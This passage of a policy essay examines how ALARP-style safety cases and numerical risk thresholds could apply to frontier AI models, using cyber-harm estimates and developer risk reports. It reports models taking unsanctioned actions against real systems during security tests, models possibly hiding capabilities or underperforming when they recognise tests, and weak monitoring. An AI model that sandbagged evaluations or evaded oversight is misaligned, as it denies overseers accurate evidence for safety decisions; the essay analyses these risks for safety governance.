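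The fourth part of the York argument covers capabilities that would be worrying in any setting, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading human oversight. For each one, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The structure leaves the developer to define "unacceptable", as AMLAS did with "sufficiently safe".

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, come closer to a practicability claim. They criticise most safety cases for advanced models for starting the argument only when development ends. They say aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test aircraft did not crash. They want developers to record how they eliminated or reduced each hazard at every stage, from choosing the training data to monitoring the released model.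 A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

Nobody understands a large model as well as engineers understand an aircraft, so a record of good design decisions is weaker evidence about how the finished model will behave. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the usual substitutes, such as random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, give "very low confidence". A developer of a general-purpose model needs evidence from both design and testing, and both are weaker than they would be for an aircraft.

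### Who pays for a further reduction

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists ALARP among the tools that developers of general-purpose AI could borrow from other industries. To use it, developers have to decide whose costs count. A stricter filter on biology questions uses some of the developer's computing power and may drive away some customers. It also leaves students without answers to some harmless questions. HSE does not let duty-holders count costs that fall on other people, so a developer who followed its rules strictly might have to install a filter that made the model useless to biologists, if doing so cost the developer little money.

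The European rule for medical devices would work better here, because it lets a manufacturer stop reducing risk when going further would do patients more harm than good. But patients both bear the risk of a device and benefit from it, whereas an engineered epidemic could kill people who had never used the model. Habli and colleagues would require the developer to show that no group bears risk without receiving any benefit.

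Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". If the harm is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, and no finite cost is disproportionate. This undermines their suggestion that ALARP resolves the problem by allowing a risk owner to deploy the system once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

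The test works only if someone gives the harm a finite value. Suppose a developer counts only the 8 billion people now alive and values each death at £1.25 million, HSE's 2003 figure, for a total of £10 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the probability of human extinction by 1 in a billion would be worth £10 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £100 million on it. If the measure lowered the probability by 1 in a million, the limit would be £100 billion. No experiment can show which of these reductions the measure achieves, so the practicability claim would depend on a guess.

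### Good practice among a few competitors

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they wrote most of the existing rules themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of twelve published safety policies. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. These elements could become relevant good practice, but the companies apply them differently.

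Two models released in April 2026 show how much the policies differ. In one test, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as "High" risk under its policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy contained no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's higher success rate triggered nothing under it.

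Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, under which any model that can complete the attack would need extra safeguards. They fix the computing budget for the test, because models do better with more of it. They would act only if the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. However, the bound they specify is above zero after a single success, however many attempts fail. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would also have a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts and so not needing the extra safeguards.

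Competition also distorts the comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose four companies sell similar models that together add $1 billion a year of expected harm, and a safeguard that would prevent nearly all of it costs each company $200 million. If only one company adopts it, most criminals switch to another model and the harm falls by only $10 million. The cost is 20 times the benefit, so each company acting alone could refuse. If all four adopt it, they spend $800 million to prevent about $1 billion of harm. Menon and colleagues found the same problem with separate ALARP claims for subsystems, except that here no single organisation is responsible for the whole.

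OpenAI's policy already accounts for what other developers do by considering "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Lee and colleagues include a template for a similar argument, because many AI systems have no certified predecessor and developers can only show that a new system is no worse than a baseline. Such comparisons are often the best available, but the baseline must not move with each release. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, ten releases raise the risk by 63% because the increases compound.

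### What a limit would count

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. They found no company that had a clear risk threshold at the time.

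"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies first set a risk threshold, then use a model of how harm could occur to work out which capabilities would exceed it. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on those capabilities, which developers can measure more reliably than risk. Deriving capability limits from a risk threshold resembles deriving the gesture component's error limit from the robot's collision limit. The weak point in both is the estimated share of failures that lead to harm.

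How strict a limit is also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. American launch regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from rockets: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, about the same total. An AI developer who set separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would also have to check that the sum was acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against counting only catastrophes, because minor harms can become intolerable when a model repeats them on a vast scale.

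Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because it involves judgements about the value of lives and the treatment of future generations. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise call setting it a social and political matter. Some laws contain figures that could serve as a starting point. For example, California's SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A limit would also need a maximum probability, which this definition doesn't include.

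#### The European code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are separate from Article 9. Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) for the European Commission, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models commit to deciding in advance how they will judge whether each serious risk is acceptable. They normally do this with measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, such as restricting or withholding the model.

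The code sets no limit and does not require developers to express risk as a probability. It therefore requires something like a target claim, with the developer choosing the target. Developers must add safeguards until the risk is acceptable, but they have no equivalent of the British duty to keep reducing an acceptable risk while practicable.

Measurable tiers are important because verbal thresholds can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. If a developer may reinterpret a threshold after seeing the results, it has not really set that threshold in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned models that "significantly help" expert teams to produce catastrophic new weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave significant help if the wording was read literally. Anthropic said this reading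 did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the wording.

### Estimating harm that has not happened

Where accident records are missing, researchers ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Researchers divide an attack into steps and estimate its frequency, success rate and harm without AI. They link each estimate to a benchmark, and experts estimate how it would change if criminals had a model with a given score on that benchmark. The experts follow a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence.

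*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine such models. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, it compares estimates from human experts with those from language models simulating experts. The human estimates were much more skewed, with a few very high values pulling the average above the 75th percentile. A claim to meet a risk target could therefore hold for the typical value but fail for the average. The paper warns against treating its results as forecasts.

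Suitable experts are also hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm, and that nobody has settled whether skilled forecasters can judge how much a model helps with one step of an attack.

#### A figure for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues calculated how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add each year if anyone could use it. For each type of attack, the extra harm is

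N₁ · P₁ · h₁ − N₀ · P₀ · h₀

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their total for the extra harm was $67.9 billion a year, which they compared with a reference level of $1 billion. Because the result is proportional to the starting estimate, it is easy to recalculate for the ends of the range.

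| Harm from cybercrime without AI, per year | Extra harm if anyone can use the model | Share of that exposure that would add $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

To meet the reference level on the central estimate, a developer who offered the model only to vetted customers would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. The researchers think keeping the model inside the company is the only option that clearly meets that level.

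The table understates the uncertainty in these figures. Its range covers only uncertainty about today's cybercrime, not uncertainty in the values the researchers chose for AI's effect (a 14% increase) and for how well each kind of restriction works. The $1 billion comes from SB-53, which counts damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from less skilled attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

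The researchers used the same method for biological weapons but declined to give a number. An attacker has to succeed at several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. AI helps more with the stages that need information than with those that need laboratory skill. Existing tests mostly measure the stages that need information, and the researchers found too little evidence to estimate the rest. The method therefore gives a number for cybercrime, which happens every day, but not for biological attacks, which are rarer and which developers fear more.

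### Not releasing the model

For a general-purpose model, the list of options that ONR expects, safest first, might be not training the model, keeping it inside the company, selling it to vetted customers, and giving everyone access with safeguards. The practicability claim should explain why the developer rejected each option safer than the one it chose.

The cyber estimate is more useful here than for the target claim. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve criminals' use of a publicly available model. On the central estimate, it would prevent about $34 billion of harm a year. It would prevent $6.8 billion if today's cybercrime is at the bottom of the range, and still $680 million if the researchers also overestimated AI's effect tenfold. The developer would have to adopt the safeguard in all three cases, although the remaining harm in the first two would be far above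 $1 billion.

Withholding the model altogether is a harder decision, because honest users would also lose all its benefits. Some of those users defend computer networks, so if the model helps them more than it helps attackers, withholding it could increase the total harm. A developer who uses this argument should estimate both effects and explain why it could not give defenders access first.

Withholding a model also does little about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because developers use their most capable models for their own research, often before anyone outside can. Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. For this risk, the options to weigh are whether to train the model and what to let it do internally,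 and a safety case written for the release date would come too late to inform those decisions.

### What developers claim in their own reports

Anthropic supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims. One is that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", which is a target claim stated in words rather than as a number. None of the eight is about whether further risk reduction is reasonably practicable.

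Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists a separate section of the report on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. Those benefits might help justify accepting some risk, but they cannot show that a particular safeguard is impracticable, because a company could be very beneficial and still have left out a cheap improvement to its monitoring.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between the first report and the second, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its view of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its automated filters. Under a practicability duty, each change would have required the company to reconsider the measures it had rejected.

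The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the models cannot hide what they are able to do. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many of the claims infer a low risk from an absence of evidence. That inference works only if the assumption holds. If it is wrong, several claims would look sound at once, just as one failure rate cleared both claims in the £400,000 example.

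#### Outside reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

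Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If a developer's target claim rests on a model's limited capability, it will not hold for long, because the next model will be more capable. Limited capability also provides little evidence about whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Of the four outcomes described earlier, METR's findings fit the one where only the target claim is true at least as well as the one where both claims are true.

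METR has also examined the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. Anthropic's February report called this risk very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report and draws on much more internal data. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

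### Why test results show less

Three counts of similar incidents show how much a failure rate depends on which cases are counted. In 2026 Anthropic looked for occasions when its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious, or about 1 in 120 million. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

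All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little opportunity to attack anyone. In the 43 runs, the testers had connected the model to the internet, switched off its usual safeguards and asked it to break into a simulated network. None of the rates is the probability of a catastrophe. A developer could also meet almost any limit on such a rate by adding harmless transcripts to the total.

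Ordinary benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that a single score does not separate what a model can sometimes do (its ceiling) from what it does every time (its floor). A model with a 95% chance of answering any given question correctly on each try has only a 77% chance of answering it correctly five times in a row, if the tries are independent.

In a safety case, a developer who argues that a model cannot help with an attack needs to know the most the model can do, while one who argues that a safeguard works needs to know how badly it can perform, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords the request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer.

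Even the ceiling may be wrong, because a model can perform below its ability. The limitations Anthropic lists for its risk assessment include the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Suppose a model can complete 20% of the tasks in a test, but completes only 12% when it recognises that it is being tested. If the developer required extra safeguards above a capability threshold of 15%, it would wrongly omit them for this model. Adding more test questions of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the incorrect 12% figure.

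### Whether to use numbers anyway

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set numerical limits despite these problems. A company that chooses its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets the company compare spending on different dangers. A limit on harm also leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards, which a fixed list of measures would not. Companies already accept some level of risk each time they release a model, and stating a number makes that decision visible.

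Their main argument against such limits is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates, and the uncertainty gives them plenty of room to do so. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that companies ask a different assessor to estimate each step of an attack so that no assessor controls the final result. For now, they think a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

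This compromise suits cyberattacks, where surveys of victims could eventually show whether the estimates were roughly right. It works less well for biological weapons and misalignment, where nobody has a credible number to inform the decision. A developer can still use numbers for parts of the argument there. It can plant examples of bad behaviour and count how many its monitors catch, or pay outside experts to attack its safeguards and record how often they succeed. Before testing, it could set limits on these rates and a confidence level, as the robot's makers did for misread gestures.

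Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from those rates still requires judgement. The safety case should name the people who made that judgement and give their reasons. It should also state which safeguards the developer would add if the probability were ten or a hundred times higher. The developer should add any cheap ones now, since it cannot rule out those higher probabilities.
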